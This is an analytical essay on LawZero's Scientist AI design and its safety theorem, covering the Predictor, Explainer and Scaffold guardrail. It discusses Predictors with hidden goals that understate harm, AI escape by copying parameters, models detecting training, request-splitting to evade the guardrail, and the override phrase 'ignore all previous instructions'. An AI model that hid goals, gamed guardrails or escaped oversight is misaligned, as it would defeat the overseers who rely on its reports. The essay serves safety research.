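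In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a system that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. They argued that forming hypotheses and designing experiments do not require an agent, and that a system can predict how people pursue their goals without having goals itself.

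*The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, divides agency into three components: the actions open to a system, its preferences about outcomes, and its intelligence. A chess engine prefers winning to losing, but the law of gravity has no preferences, so an apple falls the same way whether or not someone is under the tree. LawZero wants to keep the intelligence, limit the actions and remove the preferences.

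The 2026 design has four parts:

- Contextualization rewrites the training data so that each record shows whether it reports a fact or something that somebody said.
- The Predictor assigns a probability to any statement.
- The Explainer proposes hidden facts that would account for the data.
- The Scaffold, which is ordinary code that people can inspect, decides what to release.

### Separating claims from facts

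Contextualization gives every record one of two forms. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that has run, or a proven statement. Almost everything else becomes a communication act, which records who said something, where and when. For example, "the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is flat" can be true even though the Earth is not flat. Communication acts can also record text that makes no claim, such as "Hello!", and disputed moral statements.

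Suppose the raw data contain four kinds of text about an invented drug, K:

- a press release in which the manufacturer says that K prevents strokes
- 100 health websites that make the same claim
- a review by an independent doctor who agrees
- a table of results from a trial, in which patients taking K had as many strokes as patients taking a placebo

Contextualization turns the first three into 102 communication acts and the trial's results into factual observations. The claim that K prevents strokes is not recorded as a fact.

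An ordinary language model trained on the raw text would learn that "Drug K prevents" is usually followed by "strokes". Each additional website that repeats the claim would strengthen this association and make it harder to correct later. In the contextualized data, another such website shows only that one more website made the claim.

Choosing between the two forms takes judgement. The 2026 paper treats "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact but published scientific theories as claims, while LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement. Measurements, too, usually reach a dataset through a publication. If the manufacturer had invented the trial's table and the system stored it as a fact, the table could mislead the Predictor more than a hundred false claims would. Bengio and colleagues suggest checking data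 quality to catch such errors, and abstaining more often in safety-critical uses.

### Inferring whether the claim is true

Whenever a record says that somebody claimed something, the Explainer must list whether the claim is true among the hidden facts. The Predictor must therefore give a probability to "K prevents strokes", which nobody has observed to be true or false. The Explainer can add other hidden facts, such as "the websites copied the press release".

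Suppose the Predictor starts by giving K an even chance of working, and for now takes it as certain that the websites copied the press release. With invented figures, the evidence might look like this:

| Evidence | Probability if K works | Probability if it does not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer praises K | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 100 websites copy the press release | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
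| An independent doctor endorses K | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |
| The trial finds no difference | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

By Bayes' rule, the odds that K works are the starting odds multiplied by all four ratios:

1 × 1 × 1 × 4 × 0.1 = 0.4

Odds of 0.4 to 1 equal a probability of about 29 percent. The claims from the manufacturer and the websites don't affect the result, because they would have been the same whether or not K worked.

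The answer would be very different if each website had examined the evidence independently. Suppose each was only slightly more likely to endorse K if it worked, with a ratio of 1.2. A hundred such ratios multiply to 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 83 million, which would make K almost certain to work despite the trial. The Predictor therefore also has to judge whether the websites copied. If identical wording leads it to put that probability at 90 percent, the overall probability that K works is

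0.9 × 0.29 + 0.1 × 1.00 ≈ 0.36

The Explainer helps with this kind of calculation when the system is in use. Nobody can average over every possible hidden fact, so the Explainer proposes a few sets of facts that seem relevant. The Predictor evaluates each set, and the system averages the results. The system can also show the user which hidden facts it considered. For easy questions, the Predictor can answer in one pass. A hard mathematical conjecture, however, might look doubtful on a direct estimate but much more likely once the Explainer proposes a proof outline.

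Fornasiere and colleagues call the Explainer the generator and compare it to an untrusted prover whose arguments a trustworthy verifier checks. A misleading argument from the Explainer poses little danger as long as the Predictor evaluates it neutrally. But the Explainer can also distort an answer by leaving something out. If it never suggested that the websites had copied the press release, the system might treat them as a hundred independent sources.

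The method also assumes that the hidden statement "K prevents strokes" means what it appears to mean. A network might instead learn to treat it as "people say that K prevents strokes". Bengio and colleagues argue that this is unlikely, because a single fact about K can explain measurements, contradictory reports and claims in many languages more simply than a separate explanation for each. In this example, the wrong meaning would fit the websites but not the trial. The argument is good where there are measurements, but if everyone repeated the same myth and nobody had tested it, both meanings would fit the data equally well.

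Bengio and colleagues present these claims about meaning as assumptions to test. They suggest asking the same question in different languages, comparing answers about what is true with answers about what people claim, and looking for contradictions.

In an earlier talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio called the rewriting of data a "truthification pipeline". ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it has internally worked out to be true rather than what a person would say. Stating hidden facts in ordinary language helps because users can ask about them directly. According to the 2026 paper, the problem remains for knowledge the network cannot express in words.

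### Deciding what to release

Before deciding whether to show the user the Predictor's figure of 36 percent, the Scaffold compares the chance of serious harm if it releases the figure with the chance if it releases nothing. A patient who reads the figure might, for example, stop taking K without asking a doctor. Suppose the chance of harm is 1 in 1,000 without the figure and 1.1 in 1,000 with it. Releasing the figure would raise the odds of harm by about 10 percent, so the Scaffold would release it if its limit were a doubling of the odds.

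In LawZero's example of a refusal, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance of success at 55 percent, but the guardrail estimates a 30 percent chance that releasing this figure would cause harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1 percent, releasing the figure would raise the odds of harm about 42-fold, far beyond a doubling. The Scaffold returns a symbol that means "no prediction".

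A prediction can also change the event it describes. Suppose someone asks whether pharmacies will run out of K next month. If the system says 10 percent, nobody stocks up and the real chance stays at 10 percent. If it says 80 percent, people rush to buy K and the real chance rises to 80 percent. Both answers satisfy the condition

q = P(shortage, if the system announces q)

An ordinary forecaster rewarded for accuracy might learn to cause whichever outcome was easier to predict. The Scientist AI's training is supposed to remove this incentive by never rewarding the Predictor for the effects of its answers. The Scaffold chooses between 10 and 80 percent by following a written rule, such as preferring the safer answer. If no answer satisfies the condition, the Scaffold can release the one that comes closest. The Predictor still has to predict what would happen after each announcement, and Fornasiere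 and colleagues describe answering such "what if" questions accurately as an open problem.

LawZero also expects common jailbreaks to be much less effective. The system would treat the words "ignore all previous instructions" as a record that somebody wrote them, because the Predictor isn't trained to follow instructions in text. An attacker could still search for questions on which the Predictor underestimates harm, and the formal argument in the 2026 paper does not cover adversarial questions or prompt injection.

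### Guardrail, research aid and agent

The 2025 proposal listed three uses: checking the actions of AI agents, helping scientists, and helping researchers build superintelligent AI more safely. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reports that LawZero's immediate goal is the first of these, a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models. One of its executives said that LawZero might eventually produce a complete alternative to models such as ChatGPT and Claude.

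As a research aid, the system could estimate whether a new drug would treat a lung disease or whether a policy would reduce carbon emissions. It could also compare competing theories without assuming that the most popular one is right.

Most customers, however, want AI that does things for them. Bengio accepted this in an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, and said he had put too much emphasis on systems without agency. He proposes building an agent out of the Predictor. For each possible action, the Scaffold would query the Predictor for the probability that the action achieves both the user's goal and a safety goal. For example, an agent might have to free space on a full server. If deleting old logs had a 90 percent chance of meeting both goals, and deleting backups only 40 percent because somebody may need them, the Scaffold would choose to delete the logs.

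The goals of such an agent would be written in code that people could inspect. But a Scaffold that compares a million actions will tend to pick ones that the Predictor overrates, so small errors matter much more than when a person asks a single question. Bengio told Wiblin that the mathematics behind the Predictor's safety argument can be extended to agents. The 2026 paper does not include that extension, and its argument covers only the Predictor's own possible misalignment.

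### What exists so far

Much of the design is still a set of requirements. The 2026 paper states what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. Its claims about accuracy describe what happens as data and computing power grow without limit.

Bengio and colleagues also have not shown by experiment that the Predictor would be as capable as a language model. In principle, it could do the same work, because someone could give it an unfinished sentence, ask for the probability of the statement "the next word is 'strokes'", and repeat this for every other word. Contextualization adds information about sources, and they argue that it need not remove any. This does not settle whether a network could learn as efficiently from the new format.

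The safety argument relies on training with a large contextualized dataset, so the final Predictor would not start from an existing language model. As a cheaper test, Bengio and colleagues suggest fine-tuning an existing model on contextualized data and measuring whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately.

In late November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page listed one experiment, which used existing models rather than the Scientist AI. Researchers either switched off some of a model's internal signals or added random noise to them while it processed a particular sentence. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters, could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. With examples in the prompt, they could also learn to distinguish the two kinds of disturbance. Developers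 sometimes switch off signals during training and add noise during use, so a model might be able to detect when it is being trained. This is a reason to worry about current models, but not evidence that the Scientist AI works.

More relevant tests are in preparation. MATS's *LawZero* page, which recruits junior researchers, proposes testing whether attributing statements to their sources reduces a model's biases when some of the data come from unreliable agents. LawZero is also using artificial environments to study how partly trained models could estimate their own uncertainty. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

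Bengio launched LawZero as a non-profit in June 2025, and Mila, the AI institute he founded in Quebec, incubated it. The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* reports that donors initially gave about US$30 million and that the Gates Foundation later made a large grant. By July 2026 LawZero had about 40 staff and hoped to reach 100 within a year.

Canada and Germany named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation in February 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). In September, LawZero (2026) announced that the two governments had committed up to C$300 million. The money will help pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computers in Canada, according to Riehl's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from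 Canada and Germany* (2026).

### Can honest advice be dangerous?

The Predictor's honest answers could help someone do harm. LawZero accepts that the Predictor would have no moral concerns of its own, and relies on the guardrail to withhold dangerous answers. But a user could split a request for a toxin into 20 questions that each look harmless. The Predictor is designed to keep no memory of earlier questions, so the Scaffold would have to record them and include them when asking about harm. Even then, the user could spread the questions over several accounts.

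Fornasiere and colleagues want to restrict and regulate access to the system. They suggest two rules for a public version. Users could ask only what is true, and they could not ask how an agent would behave. The second rule would block questions such as "what would an expert chemist do in my position?", which someone could use to get advice on making drugs from a predictor. It would also block many legitimate questions, such as how patients would respond to a new clinic.

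Bengio told Wiblin that his guarantee covers harm an AI does of its own accord, not harm done by people who use AI for bad ends. He now thinks a dictatorship built with AI is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control. He therefore wants an agreement in which countries promise to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and never use it to dominate others.

### Science without experiments

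Another objection is that observation alone often cannot establish what causes what. Suppose nobody had run the trial of K, and hospital records showed fewer strokes among patients who took it. K might prevent strokes, or doctors might prescribe it mainly to healthier patients. More records of the same kind may never settle which is true, however well the Predictor reasons, but a trial that assigns K at random could.

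The Scientist AI would not run experiments itself, but it could help people choose them. One standard method is to pick the experiment that should reduce uncertainty most. Suppose the two explanations are equally likely, and the Predictor gives these probabilities:

| Study | Chance of fewer strokes with K if K works | Chance if it does not | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
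| Another year of records | 95% | 90% | 0.007 bits |

One bit of information would settle the question. The trial would provide about 80 times as much information as the records, because the records would probably look the same under either explanation. People would run the trial, and its results would go into the dataset for the next version of the Predictor. According to the 2025 proposal, experimental design of this kind makes agents trained by reinforcement learning unnecessary for scientific discovery.

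This reply works well for medicine, where people already run the trials and each one takes months or years. It is weaker for work such as debugging software, where an agent can try thousands of changes in a day and learn from each. An automatic laboratory that chose and ran its own experiments would be faster, but it would also be an agent. The most informative experiment might also be dangerous, such as one that tests how easily a virus spreads, so a guardrail would have to check the choice of experiment.

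### Cost and timing

LawZero may also run out of time or money. Training a model from scratch to match the leading ones would cost billions of dollars, according to the summary of Bengio's interview with Wiblin. Even the full C$300 million would fall well short of that.

In the transcript published by 80,000 Hours, Bengio says that his approach keeps most of the existing technology and changes only the training objective and the way developers process the data. A company that already has the computers, text and engineers could therefore adopt it without starting again. Bengio also thinks that a system trained to find out what is true could be more capable than current models.

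Wiblin asked why, then, the companies were not investing in it. Bengio replied that they were focused on small improvements to keep up with one another, and that he had not yet published the mathematics. The mathematics has been public since July 2026, but companies still have no demonstration that a Predictor can match a language model of similar cost. Wiblin suggested that a company that was falling behind would have more reason to take the risk, and Bengio found this plausible.

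Bengio also argues that even a 1 percent chance of human extinction would justify trying several approaches at once. This is a strong argument for funding the research, but it gives no reason to expect the system to be ready in time.

A guardrail could be ready sooner than a full replacement for today's models, because it only has to judge plans, not invent them. But it still has to understand what those plans would do. If an agent discovers a new way to break into a computer and the Predictor does not recognise it, even an honest guardrail may report that the action is safe.

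## The safety proof for the Scientist AI, premise by premise

A guardrail can miss a danger because the Predictor has too little information about it. It can also miss a danger that the Predictor has correctly identified, if training has given the Predictor a goal of its own that a low estimate of harm would serve. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that training the Scientist AI is extremely unlikely to produce a Predictor with such a goal. Their main theorem shows that the probability of this is at most the product of two numbers. The proof is only a few lines long, but nobody can calculate either number in practice, so the case for safety depends on arguments that both are small enough.

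### What makes a Predictor dangerous

The designers first choose a harmful event, H, and describe it in ordinary language. In one of the paper's examples, a mental-health chatbot's replies have to pass a guardrail, and H could be that the chatbot seriously harms 100 users who were healthy when they started using it. The description affects only the guardrail and the analysis, so it need not be a perfect account of human values, but users get no protection from harms it leaves out.

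Two thresholds then apply. The first, the guardrail threshold α, covers a single answer. The Scaffold withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it rather than abstaining would raise the log-odds of H by α or more. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so doubling the odds adds about 0.69. The second threshold, A_safe, covers everything the system releases while it is in use.

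A Predictor is dangerous if

log-odds of H with the guarded system − log-odds of H if it always abstained > A_safe

Suppose the chance of H is 1 in 10,000 if the system always abstains, and A_safe is 0.69. A Predictor then counts as dangerous if using it with its guardrail would raise the chance of H above about 2 in 10,000.

The probabilities in this definition are those of the Bayesian posterior, the ideal that the Predictor learns to match. They may differ from the real frequencies of harm.

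### Consequence invariance

A forecaster rewarded for accuracy can gain by making its predictions come true, just as forecasting a shortage at the pharmacies can help cause one. To remove this incentive, the Scientist AI's training must satisfy consequence invariance, which means it never favours a Predictor because of the effects its answers would have.

The Predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, which the guardrail requires. But developers must not use those effects to choose between Predictors. A company that released five versions and kept the one that led to the fewest complaints would break this rule. It would be allowed to add the complaints to the data for a later training run, as ordinary records of what happened.

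Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition based on symmetry. It uses relabellings of future events that change neither the past nor any prior probability, such as swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss. Training has to treat a Predictor and its relabelled version alike, so that neither gets an advantage from the future it would lead to.

The main example is a random walk. A marker starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step left or right each second. The chance of a step to the right equals the probability the Predictor gives it, as long as this is between 25 and 75 percent. Every forecast in that range is therefore accurate, and a Predictor could use its forecasts to steer the marker while remaining accurate.

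The symmetry here swaps left and right. A Predictor that respects it must satisfy

P(right, at position z) = 1 − P(right, at position −z)

This rules out some ways of steering but not others:

| Where the forecasts push the marker | P(right) at −3 | P(right) at 0 | P(right) at +3 | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards +5 | 75% | 75% | 75% | No |
| Back to 0 | 75% | 50% | 25% | Yes |
| Away from 0 | 25% | 50% | 75% | Yes |

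The symmetry would help if the harmful event were the marker reaching +5 and staying there, but not if it were the marker returning to 0 or moving far from 0 in either direction. More symmetries give more protection. For example, if the marker moved around a circle from a random starting point, rotating the circle would be a symmetry too, and the Predictor could not favour any position.

Few real harms are this symmetrical. An AI's escape from human control, for example, has no obvious mirror image with the same prior probability. Bengio and colleagues say that the protection's strength depends on how many symmetries move the harmful event elsewhere, but they do not analyse how many there are. They also accept that outsiders would find it hard to test whether a training process satisfies the definition.

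The definition applies to the training process because an individual Predictor will usually violate it. A newly initialised network makes random errors, which are almost never symmetrical.

### The theorem and its proof

Training starts from random parameters and processes the data in a partly random order, so the same procedure can produce many different Predictors. Each has a loss, a number that measures its disagreement with the posterior and is zero only if they match. The proof sorts all possible Predictors into loss bands, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and uses two quantities:

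- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the parameters are random.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share in any band.

Theorem 5.26 states that, at every step of training,

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

To prove this, split the probability by band:

P(dangerous) = sum over all bands of P(band) × P(dangerous, given the band)

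By the definition of C_bad, the last factor is at most C_bad times the share of dangerous Predictors that the band had before training. That share is at most R_shell. Each term in the sum is therefore at most P(band) × C_bad × R_shell. The probabilities of the bands add up to 1, so the whole sum is at most C_bad × R_shell.

If R_shell is 10⁻¹² and C_bad is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. If C_bad is 10¹², the limit is 1, which every probability satisfies.

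The theorem formally requires only that some finite C_bad exists, and that training never reaches Predictors that were impossible at the start. A finite C_bad is easy to find. If the share of dangerous Predictors in every band starts at 10⁻¹², training cannot multiply it by more than 10¹², because no share can exceed 1. If the shares differ and there are finitely many bands, one divided by the smallest nonzero share always works. Even a procedure that always produced dangerous Predictors would therefore meet the requirement, so the safety guarantee depends on evidence that C_bad is much smaller than 1/R_shell.

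Consequence invariance makes a small C_bad plausible by removing the most obvious reason for training to favour dangerous Predictors, but it does not appear in the proof.

R_shell is also easy to misunderstand, because the random networks in the low-loss bands are not typical. A typical random network has a very high loss, while these happen, by rare luck, to predict as well as a trained one. They are very capable, so the share of them that is dangerous is much harder to guess. In the transcript published by 80,000 Hours, Bengio compares the protection to the harmlessness of an untrained network and asks, "What evil can come from a randomly initialised neural net?" Almost none can come from a typical one, but that isn't enough for the theorem, which depends on the low-loss networks.

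The theorem is needed because real training always stops before the Predictor matches the posterior exactly. With an exact match, the system would be as safe as the posterior. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That is reasonable for an exact match, provided the posterior is safe. Before that point, the theorem gives the same limit for every loss band, so it does not show that a more accurate Predictor is less likely to be dangerous.

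### Does serious harm require many errors?

The first premise is that causing H takes many coordinated errors or a few enormous ones. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) illustrates this with the game of Go. If only one move in 100 is good enough at each turn, and a game takes about 100 moves, a player who moves at random wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. A player who wins regularly must therefore be aiming to win.

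The 2026 paper applies similar reasoning to the chatbot. Harming 100 users might take about 100 replies to each, all of which the guardrail wrongly judges safe, making 10,000 errors. Suppose 1 percent of the Predictors in a loss band make any given one of these errors. If the errors were independent, the share that make all of them would be

0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰

Bengio and colleagues present this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence.

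The premise fits the chatbot well because the harm builds up slowly, but it fits other cases less well. The paper lists an AI escaping human oversight by copying its parameters to an outside server among its harmful events. If the Predictor is the guardrail for a powerful agent, approving that one action might be enough to cause the harm, since the copy would not need the guardrail's approval for its later actions. Preparing the escape might take many steps, but the guardrail would have to recognise at least one of them as dangerous to prevent it.

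If a few ordinary mistakes can cause H, many Predictors are dangerous, R_shell is large, and the theorem gives no useful limit. So the premise mostly determines which harms the result covers.

### One hidden goal could cause all the errors

Errors with a common cause are not independent. Suppose one in a million Predictors in a band contains the rule "give a low estimate of harm whenever that helps the chatbot harm its users". Such a Predictor makes all 10,000 errors, so the share of dangerous Predictors is at least 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. With a C_bad of 1,000, the upper limit on the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at least 1 in 1,000.

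Nobody knows how common such rules are, but there are reasons to doubt that they are astronomically rare. The rule is short enough that, in the pharmacist example, a program that behaved well until the first power cut was only 20 bits longer than an honest one, and so about a million times less probable. Random networks differ from random programs, but many settings of a network's parameters can produce the same simple behaviour, which makes that behaviour more common than a count of possible behaviours would suggest.

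The rule also needs a way to work out which answers would help cause harm. A good Predictor already has one, because the guardrail uses it to answer that question. A hidden goal might therefore require only a small change to an honest Predictor, such as reversing the answer in certain cases.

The paper's appendix has a more careful argument for rarity, which treats a Predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each question. Suppose there are 1,000 questions, 10 of them matter to H, and a Predictor is dangerous if those 10 account for at least half of its total squared error. If the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction, the probability of this is about 10⁻¹⁴¹. (The formula printed in the appendix gives an upper limit of about 10⁻³⁵⁰, which is too low because its two inputs are the wrong way round. With the inputs swapped, the limit is about 10⁻¹³⁸.)

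This is still tiny, but a hidden goal is a reason to think some directions are much more likely than others. According to the appendix, harmful errors can be much less rare if they lie along directions that are common among Predictors with the same loss.

Bengio and colleagues reply to the objection that, whatever causes a dangerous Predictor's errors, those errors must still form a structured pattern, and such patterns are rare among Predictors with the same loss. If the Predictor underestimated a risk, it would also have to do so consistently, even when someone rephrased the question or asked about each step of the reasoning separately, and training penalises contradictions. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to carry out a long plan.

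These points would make a hidden goal harder to sustain, but they do not show how rare such a goal is. A single goal could produce consistent answers to all the rephrased questions, just as it produces the original errors. Nor would this require memory, because the Scaffold can include the conversation so far in each question about harm.

The penalty could also be very small. If questions about harm carry 10 percent of the weight in training, and the hidden goal affects one in 10,000 of them, the errors affect only 0.001 percent of the total weight. A slightly better fit on ordinary questions could offset this penalty, leaving the dangerous Predictor in the same loss band as an honest one.

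A related worry is that the posterior might attribute some of the data to a malicious agent. The paper's answer to this is more convincing. A posterior that gives weight to such an agent will also predict the harm it would do, which raises the estimates of harm and makes the guardrail withhold more.

### Can training find something so rare?

The remaining premise is that training does not greatly increase the share of dangerous Predictors. Without it, the rarity of such Predictors gives little reassurance, because training is meant to find extremely rare networks. A random network has practically no chance of predicting the weather or writing a sentence, yet training reliably produces networks that do both.

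In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares some reasoning about AI to a creationist argument against evolution. Creationists count the possible forms of something like a protein, point out that hardly any work, and conclude that nature could not have found the ones that do. The conclusion does not follow, because natural selection does not search at random.

Bengio and colleagues avoid the simplest version of this mistake in two ways. They compare Predictors that have the same loss, which accounts for training selecting accurate ones. They also argue that no training signal points towards harm. Working proteins evolve because organisms that have them leave more offspring, but under consequence invariance, training does not reward a Predictor for the harm it would cause.

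Training could still increase the share of dangerous networks without rewarding harm, if it favoured some other property that dangerous Predictors tend to have. Suppose one in 10³⁰ of the random networks in a band contains a general-purpose planner, and one in 1,000 of those is dangerous, so the share starts at 10⁻³³. Training might produce planners far more often than chance would, because planning is a compact way to predict people who make plans. If half the trained networks in that band contain a planner, and one in 1,000 of those is still dangerous, the share rises to 1 in 2,000. C_bad would then have to be at least 5 × 10²⁹.

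The numbers are invented, but the example shows why the two factors need to be considered together. An increase by a factor of 10³⁰ would be harmless if R_shell really were 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, but it could be disastrous if a common cause makes dangerous Predictors much less rare.

According to the appendix, accidental increases can happen, but their size should depend on the relatively few errors needed for H, while the rarity depends on the enormous number of possible questions. This is plausible if the dangerous errors have no common cause, but much less plausible if they come from a general ability that training favours anyway.

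Bengio told Wiblin that adding noise to training would help secure the guarantee. The paper suggests only that noise might break up accidental concentrations of dangerous Predictors, and leaves the effect on C_bad for future theory and experiments.

The guarantee also requires training from scratch. If developers began with an existing language model, the comparison would no longer be with random networks. The existing model might already have hidden goals, in which case the share of dangerous Predictors would be large before the new training began.

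### Knowledge the Predictor cannot put into words

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), or getting a network to report what it has worked out, is hard because developers often don't know the right answers. If a network has inferred from hospital records that somebody is altering patients' charts, and nobody else knows this, developers have no correct answer to train it on.

The Scientist AI's partial solution is to let users ask about facts directly. According to Bengio, this gives a one-sided guarantee. With enough data and computing power, users can trust a confident answer, but an uncertain answer may leave out something the network has inferred. This is good enough for a guardrail that blocks when the answer is uncertain.

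Most questions about future harm have no definite answer yet. Bengio therefore asks whether the posterior's probability of harm is below some threshold, a question that has a definite answer even if finding it takes a lot of computation.

The 2026 paper makes this idea exact by counting the questions on which the Predictor is much more confident than it should be. With a tolerance of 10 percent, for example, the Predictor fails if it gives a probability above 95 percent when the posterior probability is below 90 percent, or below 5 percent when the posterior probability is above 10 percent. Bengio and colleagues prove that the share of such failures falls to zero as training continues. But the proof assumes that the Predictor's answers approach the posterior's on nearly all the questions people ask, and the conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption. The result also allows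 rare failures, which an attacker could look for.

The network may have knowledge that no words describe. For example, it might detect the altered charts from a numerical pattern that nobody has named, and no statement in its explanations would reveal this. Bengio and colleagues reply that hidden knowledge is dangerous only if it leads to a pattern of wrong estimates of harm, and that the theorem covers such patterns whatever their cause. That is correct, but the protection then depends entirely on R_shell and C_bad, including when one hidden goal causes all the errors.

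In 2025 Bengio named the risk that hidden statements drift from their ordinary meaning as the part of the plan that might prove hardest.

### Harm that the theorem does not count

The theorem measures danger by the posterior, so it does not cover hazards that the data do not reveal. Suppose the chatbot's usual advice makes a certain illness worse, and nobody has recorded this. The posterior predicts no harm, so a Predictor that matches it perfectly will release the advice and still not count as dangerous. More computing power would bring the Predictor closer to the posterior, but it would not correct the posterior's error.

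The theorem also leaves out deliberate misuse and honest mistakes that are not part of a pattern. It covers only a single Predictor, so it does not show that several would be safe together.

Another gap is that harm can accumulate across answers. Suppose the guardrail releases any answer that raises the log-odds of H by less than 0.01, which is an increase of about 1 percent in the odds. If the effects add up, 1,000 answers that each stay just under the limit could raise the log-odds by nearly 10. This would multiply the odds by about 22,000 and turn a one-in-a-million risk into a risk of about 2 percent.

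Bengio and colleagues therefore also need to assume that a guarded system using the posterior itself would stay within A_safe over its whole deployment. If this is false, Predictors with almost no loss will probably be dangerous too, because they behave almost exactly like the posterior. R_shell would then be close to 1.

Developers could divide A_safe into budgets for individual answers. If A_safe is 0.69 and there are 1,000 answers, each could add at most 0.00069. This would keep the total within the limit if the effects add up, but they might reinforce one another. Budgets this small would also block many useful answers. The paper leaves their design to later work.

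An earlier criticism is that even an honest answer can lead to a dangerous agent. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, which discusses the 2025 proposal, describes a case where someone asks how to cure cancer and receives a plan that includes building an AI agent to do it. The guardrail could block the plan if the designers had counted building such an agent as harmful and the Predictor forecast the result. The theorem would not help if people decided the agent was worth the risk.

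### A test that can refute but not certify

Bengio and colleagues propose a test of their claim that dangerous Predictors are rare. Researchers would produce many Predictors, some with random parameters and some trained, group them into bands by loss, and search each band for dangerous ones. Finding many in a narrow band would refute the claim that R_shell is small.

Finding no dangerous Predictors would prove much less. To show with 95 percent confidence that they make up less than 10⁻¹² of a single band, researchers would need to sample about three trillion Predictors at random from that band and find none dangerous. They could not get this sample by initializing networks at random, because practically none would have a low enough loss. The paper suggests using methods from statistical physics, or a form of training that adds noise so that it samples networks instead of just improving one.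 These methods might reach the low-loss bands but could still miss a rare group of dangerous Predictors.

Researchers could also test the theorem's conclusion directly by counting how many complete training runs produce a dangerous Predictor. A single dangerous Predictor in 100 runs would be strong evidence against a limit of one in a billion. But 100 safe runs would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 percent.

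Recognising a dangerous Predictor is also difficult, because the definition depends on the posterior, which nobody can calculate exactly. Researchers would have to use a substitute, such as testing whether a Predictor underestimates harm in planned cases. A Predictor whose hidden goal appeared only in rare situations could pass these tests.

C_bad needs a separate test. The appendix suggests taking Predictors with similar losses and checking whether information available to the training algorithm, such as the size of its updates, can identify those in a substitute "dangerous" group. If so, training might favour that group by accident. A negative result would be some evidence that C_bad is small, but the real dangerous group could differ from the substitute.

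LawZero's first experiments will probably address a simpler question. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, Bengio describes training models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and comparing them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. Researchers would also retrain larger existing models and measure whether deception declines as retraining continues. Even testing whether the models stay capable is difficult. LawZero found that most open models' benchmark scores fall after a little retraining on any data, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to the benchmarks.

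These experiments could show that the method makes models more honest, which would be valuable even without a proof. But they would not measure R_shell or C_bad, and good results from small models might not hold for much more capable ones.

### Extending the proof to agents

The proof does not yet cover the agents that Bengio wants to build on the Predictor. LawZero described these agents in July 2026 as a subject of current research. Bengio plans to have one network both choose actions and estimate their harm.

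He accepts that no guardrail can withstand a determined adversary that is free to search for its mistakes. But if developers train both parts together, they can stop the agent from favouring actions where the estimate of harm is unreliable. The network would also estimate its own uncertainty, and the system would reject actions it could not judge.

This is a sensible way to reduce the problem, but it makes the case for a small C_bad harder to defend. For the Predictor, the argument is that nothing in training favours one outcome over another, but an agent has to choose actions because of their outcomes. If its goal is flawed, some harmful actions will achieve it very well, so the search for effective actions may favour harmful ones. An extension of the proof would have to show that the estimates of harm stay accurate for the actions this search is most likely to select.

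*AI Safety* (2026) recommends using the Scientist AI as one of several layers of protection. If an agent proposed installing a software patch, for example, the Predictor would forecast the consequences, and fixed criteria would determine whether to allow the installation, ask for further checks or human approval, or fall back on a safer option. Checks that did not rely on the Predictor's estimates would still be useful if it had a hidden goal.

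## What testing and verification after training can show

Developers can also check a trained model that wasn't designed to carry a guarantee. They can test it on many inputs or try to prove properties of the network itself. Neither method needs a new kind of training, so developers can use both on existing models.

### How many tests a limit needs

Suppose a hospital tests an AI on n cases and finds no serious errors. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would make the result less than 5 percent likely. The highest value that remains satisfies

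(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system makes no errors in n independent tests, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its error rate at about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. After 300 clean tests, a hospital can say with that confidence that the error rate is below 1 percent. To lower the limit to one in a million, it would need about three million clean tests. A single error among the n tests would raise the limit to about 4.7/n.

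An AI can answer three million questions quickly, but someone has to judge the answers. A pharmacist who spent a minute on each would need about 25 working years. A second AI could judge them faster, but the hospital would have to test that AI too.

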